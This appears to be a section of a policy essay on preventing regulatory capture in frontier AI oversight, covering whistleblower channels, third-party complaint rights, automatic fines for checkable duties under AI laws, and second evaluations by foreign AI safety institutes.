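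Protecting whistleblowers helps with cases that an inspector has missed or dropped. John Braithwaite thinks whistleblowing generally works badly and takes a huge toll on those who do it. One argument for keeping the relationships is that, according to Braithwaite, it works better when employees can tip off an inspector they know, who then finds the problem herself.

But an employee also has to trust that the inspector won't mention the tip to her friend in management, so there should be a second channel that bypasses the inspector. The regulator's own staff need one too, as the ignored warning about Southwest's planes suggests. Some will need help recognising the problem in themselves. *Regulatory capture* (Pink, 2023) describes a workshop in which officials used a scale running from "collaborative" through "conflicted", "compromised" and "captured" to "corrupted", and named complacency as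 a key factor in moving people along it.

### Who could bring a case against an AI developer?

Governments have already separated AI testing from enforcement, mostly by giving the testers no power to punish. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 11 jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or similar body, none of which had enforcement powers. This protects testers' relationships with developers, but a worrying result may never reach an enforcer, because usually nobody has a duty to report it. A law could require testers to refer any result above a published threshold to an enforcer, so that they would not have to decide whether to report a developer.

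Full tripartism would be hard to apply to AI oversight. A third party with the same access as the regulator would see unreleased models, unfixed security flaws and tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons. No government would share all of that with every member of a campaign group.

A narrower version could let a few security-cleared delegates read the test records and publish a checklist of which tests the rules required, which ones the company ran, and when. The checklist would show the missing safety test in the earlier example without revealing how the model works. But the group's members couldn't tell whether their delegate had become too lenient, and Ayres and Braithwaite rely on members to replace leaders who do. Short terms and delegates from rival groups would restore some of that accountability.

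Independent evaluators have the most expertise but the closest ties to developers. Consumer and civil liberties groups have fewer ties and less technical knowledge.

Ayres and Braithwaite would accept a group with interests of its own. They suggest that car rental firms could defend the quality of cars, and flour millers could challenge a cosy deal over wheat prices. In AI, the equivalents would be organisations that a dangerous model would harm, such as hospitals and power companies that have to defend their networks, or insurers that would pay for the damage. They have money, security staff and a selfish reason to want the tests done. Some also buy AI models and may want a new one quickly, so an association of network defenders would be a better choice than a single large customer.

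The third party would also need a legal right to act, which the frontier AI laws of California and New York give only to the attorney general. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of American AI governance, recommends turning agencies' duties into rights that affected people can enforce through complaints or lawsuits. For AI testing, the right to file a complaint that the attorney general must answer in writing within 60 days may be enough. It would cost little and wouldn't require a judge to read secret test results.

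### Which duties could carry an automatic penalty?

Automatic penalties suit duties that a clerk could check. The three main laws on frontier AI contain a few such duties, along with others that need judgement.

| Law | Duties a clerk could check | Duties that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Telling the Commission within two weeks that a model has passed the threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations; publishing a summary of training data | Assessing and reducing systemic risks; adequate cybersecurity |
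| California | Publishing a safety plan; reporting a critical incident within 15 days | Following the plan; deciding what counts as an incident |
| New York (from 2027) | Publishing a safety plan; reporting an incident within 72 hours | Following the plan; deciding what counts as an incident |

None of these laws makes the penalty automatic, since officials or courts decide the amount. A fixed daily fine for late documents would be easy to add, and officials would not have to decide whether a friend's company deserves one.

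The deadline for reporting an incident runs only from when the company learns of it, so the company controls much of the timing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator can't enforce a rule without knowing that somebody has broken it. It also notes that mechanical thresholds, such as a cap on the computing power a company may use to run a model before it complies, are harder to game but may not track risk.

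Automatic penalties for breaking a published safety plan would encourage developers to write vaguer plans. A developer that promised twelve specific tests would risk a fine for each one it missed, while one that promised "appropriate testing" would risk nothing. To prevent this, the regulator would have to set a minimum list of tests itself and update it often.

Standard scoring could narrow officials' discretion without removing it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes written rules for rating a model's risk that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way. The developer's own risk figure and the standard one would both be disclosed, and outside auditors could check the inputs. An official who wanted to go easy on a friend would have to explain the gap between the two figures. As with bank capital, the weakness is that much depends on who supplies the inputs.

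### A second evaluator from another country

If a foreign institute repeated some of the tests, a single official would find it harder to hide a result, because she would know that a colleague abroad might find whatever she left out. The leniency of American state bank examiners came to light this way, because federal examiners took turns with them. AI tests are easier to repeat than bank examinations, and the British and American institutes have already tested a Chinese model together.

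British and American testers are a poor choice for checking each other, though, since many of them know the same people in San Francisco and London. Staff at a Japanese or Korean institute would probably have fewer friends at OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute would be less independent when testing its own country's companies, or if its government were negotiating with the developer over a new data centre.

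Access to the model is the main obstacle to having a second government evaluate it. Developers may not want to give an unreleased model to another government, and the home government may object on security grounds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that outside EU law and South Korea's AI act, almost nothing in the rules it surveyed applies to a model before its release. A second evaluator would therefore usually need the developer's invitation, and the developer could decline to invite an institute known for harsh reports.

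The home regulator could get round this by making the second test a condition of its own approval and choosing the foreign institute at random from a list. The visiting testers could work on the home institute's computers, so that the model never left the country. They would report to the enforcement team as well as to the testers who had invited them, because otherwise those testers could still decide what happened to the result.
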